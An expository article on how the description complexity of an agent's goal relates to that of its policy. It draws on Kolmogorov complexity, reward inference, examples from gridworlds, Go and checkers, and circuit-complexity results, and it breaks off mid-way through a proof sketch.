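# How the complexity of an agent's goals relates to the complexity of its behavior

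## What do "goal", "behavior" and "complexity" mean here?

An agent is a person, animal or machine whose actions make sense as the pursuit of a goal. Both the goal and the actions can be described, and one description may be longer than the other. Several fields study how the two relate. Algorithmic information theory measures how much information an object contains, and computational complexity theory measures how much computation it takes to produce one. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer goals from observed actions. Those in agent foundations, a more philosophical field, ask what it takes for a system to have a goal.

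AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is rewarded in Go only for winning. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2019) notes that the program therefore has no incentive to win by more points, and that once its win is secure it often makes moves that look clearly bad to a human player. This goal can be stated in one line, but describing the play that serves it takes much more. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that the program started from random moves, with no knowledge beyond the rules, and reached a superhuman level in Go, chess and shogi within 24 hours.

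A household thermostat also has a one-line goal, which is to keep the room at 20 degrees. Its behavior can be described in one line too, since it heats when the room is colder than that and otherwise stops. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that beliefs and goals are worth ascribing to a machine, even one as simple as a thermostat, whenever doing so helps people understand, predict or repair it.

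So two goals of about the same length go with behaviors of very different size. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) raise the same puzzle in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* when they ask where the information in AlphaZero's trained network comes from. The rules of the game and the learning algorithm are both short, yet the network is large and plays better than any human. Standard information theory seems to imply that the program learned almost nothing, which Finzi and colleagues think is clearly wrong. Whether it is wrong depends on what "information" and "behavior" mean.

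### Goals, policies and records

An environment consists of states, actions, a starting state and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) write this as MDP/R, a Markov decision process without a reward function. For the thermostat, the states are temperatures and the transition rule is the physics of the room. For a Go player, the states are board positions and the transition rule includes the opponent's replies.

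A policy is the complete rule for what the agent would do in every state. It may assign probabilities to actions, or it may pick a single action per state, in which case it is deterministic. The word "behavior", with no further qualification, means the policy. A trajectory is the finite record of states and actions that an observer actually gets to see. (Some authors, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, among them, keep "trajectory" for infinite sequences and call the finite record a fragment.)

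Goals come in two mathematical forms. A reward function R gives a number to each step. The usual way to score a whole trajectory is to add up the rewards, shrinking later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives the return:

G = R(step 0) + γ·R(step 1) + γ²·R(step 2) + …

A utility function scores the whole history at once. The return is one example, but some utility functions cannot be split into a separate score for each step. If the goal is to visit a certain room exactly twice, the second visit should raise the score and the third should lower it, but a reward function that depends only on the current step must give both visits the same reward.

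A policy is optimal for a goal if no other policy has a higher expected score, and uniquely optimal if every other policy has a lower expected score. Many goals can make the same policy uniquely optimal, and the one with the shortest description is the policy's simplest fitting goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann use "planner" for the function that turns an agent's goal, given as a reward function, into a policy for the environment at hand. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, as well as all its biases and mistakes. AlphaZero's planner is its training procedure together with the search it runs before each move. A planner and a reward function that together produce an observed policy form a decomposition of that policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behavior. Identifiability is the extent to which observations of a given kind determine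 the reward function.

Under these definitions, any information in a policy must come from the goal, the environment, the planner, or arbitrary choices and noise. Computing time is separate from information content, and confusing the two causes much of the trouble in this subject.

A policy can also be simpler or more complex than the trajectory it produces. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, describes an environment that emits a patternless stream of bits and gives the best reward for repeating each bit back. The policy, "copy the input", is about as simple as a policy can be, but the record of actions is as patternless as the stream because all of its irregularity comes from the environment. In the opposite case, if AlphaZero's opponent resigns after the first stone, the record is a single move, and we can learn almost nothing from it about the enormous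 policy that produced it. Hernández-Orallo also observes that agents with policies of very different complexity can produce the same sequence of actions.

### The length of the shortest program

The standard measure of how much information a single object contains is Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at independently in the 1960s. If the object is written as a string of bits x, its complexity K(x) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. A string of ten thousand ones has low complexity because a short loop can print it. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a survey by Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), explains that the definition extends to functions, so it also covers policies. The complexity of a policy is the length of the shortest program that takes a state as input and returns the policy's action for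 that state.

The length of the shortest program for x depends on the programming language. Suppose the shortest Java program for x has 5,000 bits. A LISP programmer can write a Java interpreter in LISP, feed it those 5,000 bits, and get x. The LISP complexity of x therefore exceeds its Java complexity by at most the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. The same argument works with the languages swapped, so changing languages changes K by at most a constant that depends on the two languages and not on x.

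However, the constant can be large, and the theorem sets no limit on it in advance. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) stresses that for short strings the constant can outweigh everything else. Grünwald and Vitányi call a statement of the form "K(a) = b" not very meaningful. The theory is more useful for describing how complexity grows along a family of increasingly long objects.

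*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) takes the dependence on language much further. It argues that if the vocabulary is unrestricted, every behavior has a one-word name, so all behaviors are equally simple and complexity is an artifact of whatever layer interprets the words. This objection is hard to answer for a single small object. It is weaker for a growing family of objects, because no fixed programming language can have short names for more than a few of them.

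The reason is a counting argument. There are fewer than 2^m strings shorter than m bits, so fewer than 2^m objects can have descriptions that short. Among all strings of n bits, the fraction with complexity below n − k is therefore less than 1 in 2^k. For example, any compression scheme can shorten fewer than one in a thousand of these strings by more than ten bits. Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, and such strings are called random in algorithmic information theory.

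The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) compares this to sending a file to a friend who already has a similar one, so the message only needs to contain the difference. For agents, x is naturally the policy and y the environment. For example, a description of how to play Go is shorter for someone who already knows the rules.

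No program can compute K. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is at least some number m. This longer program consists of a fixed part plus the digits of m, which take only about log m bits. For large enough m, it would be far shorter than m bits and yet print a string that, by definition, no program shorter than m bits can print.

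We can compute upper bounds on K(x) by running every program up to slightly longer than x for a thousand steps, then for a million, and so on, and keeping the shortest one that has printed x so far. The bound can only go down, and it eventually reaches K(x). In general, we can't tell when that has happened, because a shorter program may still be running. We can't always settle the question by proof either, because no formal system can prove that a particular string has complexity above a certain limit.

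K also gives a way to weigh hypotheses. The Solomonoff prior assigns to a string x the probability that a universal computer, running a program generated by coin flips, prints output beginning with x. Each program of length ℓ that does so contributes 2^−ℓ, so one extra bit halves its weight, and the total for x is roughly 2^−K(x) (Hutter 2007, *Algorithmic Information Theory*). The prior is a mathematical form of Occam's razor and, like K, is uncomputable.

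### Description, cost and appearance

In ordinary speech, "complex" can refer to any of three properties. Description complexity, K, is the length of a thing's shortest description. Computational complexity is the time, memory or circuit size needed to produce an object or carry out a policy. Apparent complexity is how irregular a thing looks to an observer, or how little a practical compression program can shrink it.

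| Object | Description complexity | Computational cost | Apparent complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First million binary digits of pi | A short program, plus about 20 bits for "one million" | Small on a modern computer | High: the digits look like coin flips |
| Record of a million coin flips | About a million bits, almost certainly | Trivial: the program just copies the record out | High |
| Picture of the Mandelbrot set | A few lines, plus the resolution and an iteration limit | Grows with the resolution and the limit | High along the edge of the set |

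The Mandelbrot set contains every complex number c for which z stays bounded when we start with z = 0 and repeatedly replace z with z² + c. Pictures of it show spirals and filaments at every magnification. A sharper picture takes more computation, because the program runs every allowed repetition for points inside the set, but the program grows only by the few digits needed to state the new settings. The gap between computation and program length can be much larger. A program that searches every possible continuation of a Go game and then picks a best move would also be short, but no computer could finish running it from the opening position. Hutter describes one way to combine length and time, due to Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. Logical depth, which concerns the running time of an object's shortest programs, is another attempt to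 capture what K leaves out.

Researchers usually measure apparent complexity with a file compressor such as gzip. In *Generating behavioral acts of predetermined apparent complexity*, Olifer (2017) applied this method to strings representing the readings of an agent's actuators. A file of 1,024 random bytes grew to 1,053 bytes, while a file of 1,024 zero bytes shrank to 35. The method works for regularities that the compressor can detect. It fails completely on the binary digits of pi, giving the same result as for coin flips.

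Noise also inflates the figure. Olifer compared action sequences in which half the bits were random with sequences that repeated a short pattern. The half-random sequences compressed to about 4,159 bits on average and the repeating ones to about 347. But 4,096 of the 4,159 bits only recorded which of the permitted variations had occurred. Subtracting the bits due to permitted variation from both totals reversed the ranking, leaving 63 bits for the half-random sequences and 343 for the repeating ones.

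How complex something looks therefore depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret seed into a long string. K of the string is at most the length of the seed plus a constant. Yet nearly every bit is unpredictable to an observer who lacks the seed and has a realistic amount of computing time, provided that the generators cryptographers rely on are as secure as they believe. An agent whose policy used such a generator would look irregular to such an observer, even though its behavior had a short description.

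### A grid of a hundred cells

In a toy example, an agent moves on a 10 by 10 grid. In each cell it can move up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. A deterministic policy picks one of four moves for each of the 100 cells, so there are 4^100 = 2^200 policies, or about 1.6 × 10^60. Labels of equal length for N items need log₂ N bits each, so a table that can express any policy takes 200 bits, two for each cell.

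A goal of the form "reach cell x" gives a reward of 1 on arrival and ends the episode there, and discounting makes an earlier arrival better. There are 100 such goals, so naming one takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits. A planner that finds shortest paths can turn the goal into a full table of moves, but it needs a rule for ties, such as "go sideways first". For any x, 81 cells lie in neither its row nor its column, and from each of them two moves are equally good, so the goal alone makes no policy uniquely optimal.

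An observer of this agent sees only part of the table. A shortest walk from one corner to the opposite corner takes 18 moves, so it reveals only 18 of the 100 entries, or at most 36 of the 200 bits.

These figures are code lengths in a fixed scheme, not values of K. The 6.6 bits suffice only for a reader who already knows the grid, the planner, the tie-breaking rule and the fact that the message names a cell. In a real programming language, the instructions for reading and printing a table could easily take more than 200 bits. A contrived language could also give any chosen policy a one-symbol name, as Armstrong and Mindermann mention for decompositions. At this size, the constant that depends on the choice of language is as large as the complexity being measured.

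The choice of programming language matters less to the comparison as the grid grows. On a board of n by n cells, a table takes 2n² bits and a target takes 2 log₂ n. With a thousand cells on each side, the table takes two million bits and the target about 20, while the number of bits needed to translate from one programming language to another stays the same.

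## Can behavior contain more information than the goal behind it?

If a program can compute a policy from a goal, the policy contains roughly no more information than the goal and the program together. For example, an agent might head for a target on a grid with a thousand cells on each side. A complete table of its moves is about a hundred thousand times longer than the 20 bits that name the target, but a program that finds shortest paths can print the whole table from those 20 bits.

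### From the goal to the policy

Suppose a planner P turns a goal R and an environment E into a policy π, and suppose the planner is computable, meaning that some program can do its work. Let p, r and e be the shortest programs that output P, R and E, so that their lengths are K(P), K(R) and K(E). We can then write a master program with three steps:

1. Read p, r and e in turn and run each of them, which yields the planner, the goal and the environment.
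2. Run the planner on the goal and the environment, which yields π.
3. Take a state as input and return the action that π assigns to it.

These instructions have some length c, which stays the same whatever the planner, goal and environment are. The instructions followed by p, r and e make a complete program for π. The shortest program for π can't be longer than this one, so

K(π) ≤ K(R) + K(E) + K(P) + c.

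Mathematicians usually write O(1) instead of c, meaning a quantity that stays below a fixed bound. The master program also has to detect where p ends and r begins. The standard solution is to allow only programs that mark their own end, which makes K slightly larger, but the argument still holds.

The right-hand side is often larger than necessary because it counts shared information more than once. In Go, for example, the program for the rules and the program for the winning condition both need a description of the board, but a single program for both would need it only once.

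The planner's complexity, K(P), can be very small. If the environment is finite and its probabilities and rewards are fractions, a planner can list every policy, calculate each one's exact score, and return the first that no other policy beats. This takes perhaps a page of code. On the 10 by 10 grid it would have to check about 10^60 policies, but running time doesn't affect K. With this planner, K(P) is a constant, and the bound becomes K(π) ≤ K(R) + K(E) + O(1).

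Hernández-Orallo proves a version of this in which the environment includes the reward function and any other agents. His program simulates every possible sequence of actions for t steps, keeps those that collect the most reward, and picks one by a fixed rule. The program needs only the environment and t, so the simplest of the best sequences has complexity at most K(E) + K(t) + O(1). An episode of a million steps adds about 20 bits to the bound. The same bound holds for the simplest of the best policies. There is no matching lower bound, because trivial behavior may be optimal even in a very complicated environment. Hernández-Orallo also points out that the upper bound can fail for complexity measures that count running time, such as Levin's. For example, a chess player who knows the rules and all of the opponent's replies still needs a lot of computation to find the quickest win.

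Platanios, Saparov and Mitchell (2020) give a similar proof in *Jelly Bean World*, a paper on agents that never stop learning. They define the complexity of an environment as the length of the shortest program that acts optimally in it, and show that this length exceeds K of the environment, reward included, by at most a constant. The program in their proof looks ahead over everything that could happen up to some distant time T and takes the action with the highest expected reward. They argue that a large enough T gives the same action as looking ahead forever.

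The proof does not explain how the program finds that T. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and later ones shrink by a factor γ per step, everything from step T onward can add at most γ^T/(1 − γ). The program can therefore keep raising T until the best action leads by more than this amount. However, if two actions are exactly tied for best, neither ever leads by that much and the search never ends. In a finite environment, the program can calculate the scores exactly and recognize the tie.

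### From the policy back to the goal

The bound so far runs from goals to policies. For the other direction, we need a way to turn any deterministic policy π into a goal, and Armstrong and Mindermann give a simple one. They define a reward function R_π by

R_π(s, a) = 1 if a is the action that π takes in state s, and 0 otherwise.

A program can compute R_π for a given state and action by running π on the state and returning 1 if the result matches the action and 0 otherwise. The comparison adds only a fixed number of instructions to the program for π, so K(R_π) ≤ K(π) + O(1).

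The policy π is also uniquely optimal for this reward, provided that a policy's score depends on what it does in every state. If the agent always starts in the same place, its choices in states that it never reaches make no difference, and policies that differ only there would tie. So let the agent start in a random state, with every state having some chance. Then π earns 1 at every step, which is the most that any policy can earn. Every other policy does something different in at least one state, sometimes starts in that state, and loses a point when it does. (If some actions end the episode early, another policy might collect more by staying in the game longer. Paying 0 for π's action and −1 for any other closes this loophole.)

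On the 10 by 10 grid, R_π is a table with 400 entries, one for each combination of a cell and a move. Each cell has a single 1 among its four entries, and specifying which entry is the 1 takes two bits. The goal therefore takes 200 bits to write down, as many as the table of moves.

Now take any goal R that makes π uniquely optimal in E, and let P be a planner that always finds an optimal policy. There is only one to find, so P returns π. For a reader who already has E and P, a description of R is therefore also a description of π, apart from a constant number of instructions:

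K(π|E, P) ≤ K(R|E, P) + O(1).

This holds for every fitting goal, including the simplest. R_π also fits, so the simplest fitting goal can't be longer than R_π, which is at most a constant longer than π. Given the environment and the planner, the simplest fitting goal is therefore as complex as the policy, up to a constant.

If the environment E and the planner P are not given in advance, the complexity of the simplest goal that fits the policy is at most K(π) + O(1) and at least K(π) − K(E) − K(P) − O(1). When the environment and the planner are both simple, this range is narrow, so a uniquely optimal policy with a very long shortest description must come from a goal whose shortest description is nearly as long. This limits any attempt to measure how goal-directed a system is by how much more complex its policy is than its goal.

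The goal R_π amounts to "do what π does". Armstrong and Mindermann treat it as a degenerate explanation of behavior, one that fits every deterministic policy equally well. It still works for a bound on description length, which only requires a goal that fits the policy and whose description is no longer than the policy's. The goal doesn't have to be something anyone would recognize as a purpose.

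The argument requires the policy to be uniquely optimal for the goal. A reward that is always zero has a very short description, and every policy is optimal for it. By the counting argument, nearly all of the grid's policies have no description much shorter than their tables. If a goal only had to make the policy optimal, the zero reward would be the simplest fitting goal for nearly all of them, and we could learn nothing about a policy's complexity from the complexity of its goal.

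The zero reward doesn't violate the first inequality, because that inequality concerns the policy the planner returns. Given a zero reward, the planner that lists all policies returns the first on its list, which might be "always go up". To make it return a particular irregular policy, we have to build that policy into the planner.

### Where the extra information can come from

A policy can still be much more complex than its goal. The extra complexity can come from the environment, the planner, arbitrary choices between equally good actions, or noise. It can also arise when no program can compute the planner's output.

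Behavior can also contain information from the environment. Suppose the agent on the 10 by 10 grid moves by pressing one of four buttons, and each cell has its own random assignment of buttons to directions. The goal "reach cell x" still takes 6.6 bits. But an agent that moves sideways before moving up or down has to know, in each of the 99 other cells, which button moves it in the direction it needs to go. That takes two bits per cell, or 198 in total, all of which come from the button assignments. The complete assignments contain more than twice as much information, about 4.6 bits per cell, because four buttons can match four directions in 24 ways.

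*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) proves a general result about how much someone who knows nothing about an environment would learn about it from seeing its optimal policy. The environment has n states and m actions, and its transition probabilities are random, with every possible set equally likely. The reward depends only on the state and differs between at least two states. For any such reward, the optimal deterministic policy provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. With 100 states and 4 actions, this is 200 bits, the number needed to list one action for every state.

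The proof first shows that all m^n policies are equally likely to be optimal. For any two policies, we can swap the effects of the actions they choose in every state where they differ. This turns each environment in which one policy is optimal into an equally likely environment in which the other is. The proof then shows that ties almost never occur. The difference between any two policies' scores is a real analytic function of the transition probabilities, which is a strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero, and Harwood and colleagues construct an environment where it isn't zero. So exactly one of m^n equally likely policies is optimal, and finding out which one provides log₂(m^n) = n log₂ m bits.

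This is Shannon information, an average over random environments, whereas K applies to a single object. Harwood and colleagues leave a version for algorithmic information to future work, but a counting argument gives a partial one. Since every policy is equally likely to be optimal, fewer than one environment in a thousand has an optimal policy with a description more than ten bits shorter than its 200-bit table, even if the goal is as simple as "be in state 1". The result covers only optimal, memoryless policies for agents that can see exactly which state they are in. It also depends on actions having no consistent meaning across states. On an ordinary grid, where "up" means up in every cell, both the environment and the best policies can have very short descriptions, and several policies often tie for best.

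The planner can also supply information. In the extreme case, what Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent planner ignores the goal and always returns the same policy π. It produces π even when paired with the zero reward, so the planner contains all the information in π. Less extreme planners might follow long lists of habits and rules of thumb, and each rule that can't be derived from the others adds to K(P).

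A short planner adds very little information to the goal it is given, no matter how long it runs. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* illustrates this with a program that defines an artificial biology, runs 10^44 simulated organisms through an evolutionary competition, and prints the one with the highest score. The winner may look intricate, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than that of the program. If someone made a few million random changes to the running simulation, the complexity would rise sharply, but it would hardly rise if they chose the changes by a compact criterion, because a description could state the criterion instead of the changes.

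Noise can make an agent's trajectory long to describe even when its policy is short. Suppose an agent tosses a coin whenever two moves are equally good. Its policy is short, because "toss a coin when two moves tie" describes it completely, but each toss adds a bit to the record of what the agent did. If a planner instead tosses the coins in advance and writes the results into a table for the agent to follow, the random bits become part of the policy. The same happens when a neural network is trained from a random starting point. If the randomness comes from a pseudorandom generator, a description only has to include the seed, but if it comes from physical noise, the description may have to include all of the noise.

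The bound also requires a computable planner, which sometimes doesn't exist even when the goal and the environment both have short programs. One example is an environment with one state for every computer program. In each state, the agent can pass, which earns half a point immediately, or bet. If it bets, the environment runs the program step by step and gives one point if the program ever stops. The agent's goal is to get the highest total, no matter how long it takes. It should bet exactly when the program would eventually stop, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly in every case. No program can therefore carry out the best policy, so the policy's complexity is infinite.

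Even so, any finite part of that policy contains little extra information. To fill in the table for the first million programs, we only need to know how many of them eventually stop, which takes about 20 bits. We can run them all in parallel until that many have stopped, at which point we know the rest never will.

A variation of the game makes the gap as large as possible. Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that a program generated by coin flips ever stops. The environment can compute increasingly accurate estimates of Ω by running more programs for longer, and each binary digit of the estimate eventually stops changing. In state n, the agent guesses the nth digit once and then receives a point at every step where its guess matches the current estimate. The policy with the highest long-run average score is to give the true digits of Ω. Chaitin showed that the first million of these digits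 have a complexity of about a million bits, so the best policy is as patternless as a record of coin flips, even though the rules of the game fit in a paragraph.

### What ties cost on the grid

On the ordinary 10 by 10 grid, most of the information in an optimal policy can come from arbitrary choices. For the goal "reach cell x", two moves are equally good in each of the 81 cells outside the target's row and column, and there is no choice in the other cells. Each target therefore has 2^81 optimal policies. Specifying one policy takes about 88 bits, of which 6.6 identify the target and 81 record the choices.

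More than nine tenths of those bits carry no information about the goal. An observer who saw how irregular the agent's entire policy was might conclude that the agent had a complicated goal. The imbalance is much greater on a grid with a thousand cells on each side, where the ties take 998,001 bits and the target takes 20.

A fixed rule such as "go sideways first" settles every tie, which removes nearly all of this extra information. The rule takes a few instructions to state, however large the grid is. Describing the policy then takes 6.6 bits plus the length of the rule.

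The rule can also be part of the goal instead of the planner. Suppose the agent receives a tiny bonus for each sideways step, too small to be worth a detour. All shortest paths from a given cell contain the same number of sideways steps, but discounting makes earlier bonuses worth more, so "sideways first" becomes uniquely optimal. This makes the goal only slightly longer. We can also make an irregular optimal policy uniquely optimal by adding a tiny bonus for the chosen move in each of the 81 cells, but the goal then has to list all 81 choices and takes about 88 bits. The goal now contains the 81 bits that were previously in the arbitrary choices, as the equality between policies and their simplest fitting goals requires.

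Another approach is to prefer simple behavior itself. *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021) defines the execution complexity of a policy as K of the sequence of actions it produces from a given starting state. The paper looks for action sequences with high total reward and low complexity, weighting complexity by β. If β is positive but small enough, the agent gives up no reward, and complexity only decides between equally good policies. The paper calls the policies chosen this way simple optimal policies. On the small grid, there are 48,620 shortest walks between opposite corners, so picking out an arbitrary one takes 15.6 bits. "Nine steps right, then nine steps up" is one of the simplest.

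No program can always find the simplest optimal sequence, because K is uncomputable. That sequence still can't be much more complex than the goal and the environment together, because it is by definition at least as simple as the optimal sequence any computable planner would choose.

### Simple problems with complex solutions

In a 2010 post on the online forum LessWrong, Wei Dai argued that agents with complex values might still create a simple future. Tim Tyler replied in a comment that he more often saw people make the opposite mistake of assuming that a complex outcome must come from complex values. His examples were the goal of having as many offspring as possible, which has led to the immense diversity of living things, and the goal of winning at Go, which has led to elaborate Go-playing programs. He also mentioned the r-pentomino, a pattern of five cells in John Conway's Game of Life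 that grows into a large, messy arrangement under a few simple rules.

Another commenter asked whether Tyler meant Kolmogorov complexity, since by that measure the best outcome for a simple goal would have low complexity. Tyler accepted the measure but said the claim was wrong. The discussion then turned to an imaginary agent that wants to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Tyler argued that this would involve intergalactic travel, stellar farming, nuclear fusion and the conquest of any rival civilizations, which all seemed to him to require great complexity. His opponents answered that he was confusing technical complexity with things that only look complex, such as the Mandelbrot set. Tyler conceded that the r-pentomino had been a bad example for Kolmogorov complexity.

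The argument against him was the simplest form of the upper bound. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, a program can go through all of them and pick the one with the highest utility. The complexity of that outcome is then at most the complexity of the set of outcomes plus that of the utility function, plus a constant. One commenter wrote that "There are no simple problems with complex solutions", since on this view specifying the problem already specifies the solution.

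As stated, the slogan is false, and someone in the discussion soon gave a counterexample. "Find a root of y = sin(x)" is a simple problem, and every whole multiple of π solves it. If the multiplier is a patternless number with a million digits, the solution is very complex. The commenter accepted this and revised the claim to say that no simple problem has *only* complex solutions. The sine problem is consistent with the revised claim because x = 0 also solves it.

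The revised claim is correct for any problem that has a solution, as long as a program can check whether a candidate works. A short program can list all candidates in order and print the first one that passes the check. For example, the four-color theorem says that four colors are always enough to color a map so that neighboring regions differ. All known proofs of it are very long, but a short program can go through all possible proofs until it finds a correct one, so at least one proof has low complexity.

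The revised claim also fails if no program can check the candidates. One commenter asked, apparently as a joke, for the smallest number that no English sentence of fewer than ten thousand words can describe. A precise version is to find a string of a million bits whose Kolmogorov complexity is at least a million. The counting argument shows that such strings exist, and the problem takes one sentence to state, but every solution is complex by definition. This does not contradict the inequality K(π) ≤ K(R) + K(E) + K(P) + O(1), because no program can compute a reward for finding such a string.

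Tyler's side also had a good point that specifying a particular galaxy-conquering civilization would take a great many bits, which would come from the large amount of information in its galaxy. His opponents replied that the request "find me a galaxy-conquering civilization" is short, so if such civilizations exist, at least one of them has low complexity. That reply assumes that a program can search through the possibilities in a fixed order. An actual agent can't choose its galaxy and has to deal with the stars and rivals that happen to be there. Its behavior may have to reflect them in detail, just as the behavior of the agent with the rewired buttons has to reflect the wiring.

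An argument in Yudkowsky's essay helps reconcile the two positions. If the laws of physics take 500 bits to write down and leave nothing to chance, a program of about that length could produce the entire universe, including every civilization in it. A program that printed only the Earth would have to be far longer, because it would also need to specify where the Earth is. Since a whole can be simpler than one of its parts, the complete policy "conquer whatever galaxy you find yourself in" may be short, even though recording the history of one particular conquest takes an enormous number of bits.

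The two sides also differed over computing time. When Tyler asked for a simple method of conquering other civilizations, someone suggested building AIXItl, a theoretical agent that searches through all programs up to a certain length and running time. Both limits could be a googolplex, an enormous number with a very short description. Tyler objected that an agent that had to finish in a reasonable time would need a lot of additional machinery. His objection is consistent with the upper bound, which guarantees a short program for the policy but doesn't limit its running time. The Go programs he had in mind are long partly because they have to choose each move within a time limit.

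## Why can a goal stated in a few lines demand so much computation?

A policy with a short description can still be infeasible to run. A program that searches every continuation of a game is one example. Checkers gives an idea of how much computation perfect play requires.

### Perfect play in checkers

The rules of checkers fit on a page and the goal of winning fits in a line, but the game has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta began trying to solve it in 1989. In 2007, after running dozens of computers on the problem for years, they announced that the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake.

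A program for perfect play can still be short. It lists all positions, marks those where the game is over, and works backward. A position is won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. When no more marks can be added, the remaining positions are draws. The program takes perhaps a page of code beyond the rules, so the policy has low Kolmogorov complexity. But at two bits per position, storing the marks would take about 125 million one-terabyte disks.

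Schaeffer and colleagues worked backward only through the positions with ten or fewer pieces. There are about 39 trillion of these, roughly one in 13 million of the total, and the results took up 237 gigabytes after compression. A forward search then connected the opening to these positions. It could skip most other positions because proving a draw requires only one adequate reply to each opposing move. The result, which took 18 years of work, shows how to draw from the opening position but doesn't give the best move in every position.

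Complexity theory is of little use for a board of one fixed size, because a large enough table could list the answer for every position. Theorists therefore study checkers on boards of n by n squares. In 1984, J. M. Robson proved that deciding which player can force a win in this version is as hard as any problem that computers can solve in exponential time. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns had shown in the 1960s that some of those problems can't be solved much faster. So no program can decide every position in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. This result doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

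A small change to the game extends this result to policies. Suppose a win is worth one point, any other outcome is worth nothing, and the agent may take half a point instead of playing. Against a perfect opponent, it should play exactly when it can force a win. No program can make that choice correctly for every starting position in polynomial time.

### Measures that include time

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't register any of this cost, but Levin's measure, written Kt, does:

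Kt(x) = the minimum, over all programs p that print x, of length(p) + log₂(running time of p)

Doubling a program's running time increases Kt as much as adding one bit to its length. This weighting reflects the time it takes to search for a program. If someone runs all programs in parallel and halves a program's share of the time for every extra bit of length, they will find x after roughly 2^Kt(x) steps. Unlike K, Kt is computable, because only finitely many programs fit within any given limit on length and time.

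Counting running time by its logarithm adds little to a program's complexity. A program that spends a million steps on each position in checkers adds only about 89 bits. Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, and a program that took one step for each would add about 566 bits, or 71 bytes, although no physical computer could finish running it. A stricter approach is to set a time limit t and find the shortest program that prints x within t steps. As the limit gets tighter, the program may have to contain more of the answer in advance.

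Charles Bennett's logical depth, which he set out in 1988, measures running time separately from program length. In one version, the depth of a string x is the running time of the fastest program that prints x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest one. The allowance of s bits keeps the depth from depending on a program that is one bit shorter but vastly slower. A string of a million zeros is shallow, and so is a record of coin flips, because a program that copies out the record is about as short as any. A full table of perfect checkers moves seems to be deep, since all known short programs for it are very slow.

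Bennett also proved the slow growth law, which says that a fast process can't turn shallow objects into a deep one. The rules and the goal of checkers are shallow. If the table of perfect moves is deep, a planner that produces it quickly must already contain the results of a long computation.

### A policy with no small circuit

The checkers environment takes a lot of computation to run because it includes an opponent who plays perfectly. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) shows that a simple goal can require a policy that takes a lot of computation even when the environment consists only of simple local rules and coin flips. The paper studies factored Markov decision processes, in which each state is a list of variables.

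Suppose there are 100 variables, each either 0 or 1, and two possible actions. There are 2^100 states, about 10^30, so nobody could write down the transition probabilities state by state. But if the next value of each variable depends only on the action and the current values of three variables, a table with 16 rows is enough to specify how that variable changes. The whole environment can then be described with 1,600 numbers. The reward in the paper is linear, meaning a weighted sum of the variables. In the environments used in the proof, it depends on only one variable, which shows whether the agent has succeeded.

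Earlier work had shown that computing an optimal policy from such a description is intractable. That left open whether each environment might still have a compact policy that is hard to find. In graph coloring, for example, if three colors are enough to color a network so that connected nodes differ, a short list of each node's color proves it, even though finding that list may be very hard.

Allender and colleagues rule this out for their family, under an assumption that most complexity theorists believe. They measure the size of a policy by the number of gates in the smallest Boolean circuit (a network of AND, OR and NOT gates) that computes it. The circuit's designer may spend unlimited time on it in advance, so its size reflects only the work left when the agent chooses an action. Neural networks and the other standard ways of storing a policy can be converted into circuits of comparable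 size.

The theorem concerns a fixed sequence of environments M₁, M₂, M₃, ... whose descriptions grow only polynomially with n. For any polynomial limit on circuit size and any polynomial a(n), there are infinitely many n for which no circuit within the limit computes a policy for Mₙ that earns more than 1/a(n) of the optimal expected reward. So in some of these environments, circuits within the limit can't earn even one percent of the optimal expected reward.

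The assumption is that PSPACE is not contained in P/poly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One of the hardest problems in PSPACE is deciding who wins from a given position in the board game Hex on an n by n board. P/poly is the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length. If the assumption holds, at least one problem in PSPACE cannot be solved by any family of polynomial-size circuits.

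The proof uses an Arthur–Merlin game, a conversation in which Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, tries to convince Arthur of some claim, such as "the first player wins from this Hex position". Arthur has limited computing time and a coin to flip. He asks random questions, then accepts or rejects the claim. Merlin can always get Arthur to accept a true claim, but Arthur almost certainly rejects a false one, whatever Merlin does. A result from around 1990 shows that every problem in PSPACE has such a game with a polynomial number of rounds.

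The agent plays the part of Merlin, and the environment is Arthur:

1. The state is a complete snapshot of Arthur's computation, written as a list of bits. It includes the claim under discussion.
2. When it is Merlin's turn, the agent's action is the next bit of the message. When Arthur is tossing a coin or calculating, the action makes no difference.
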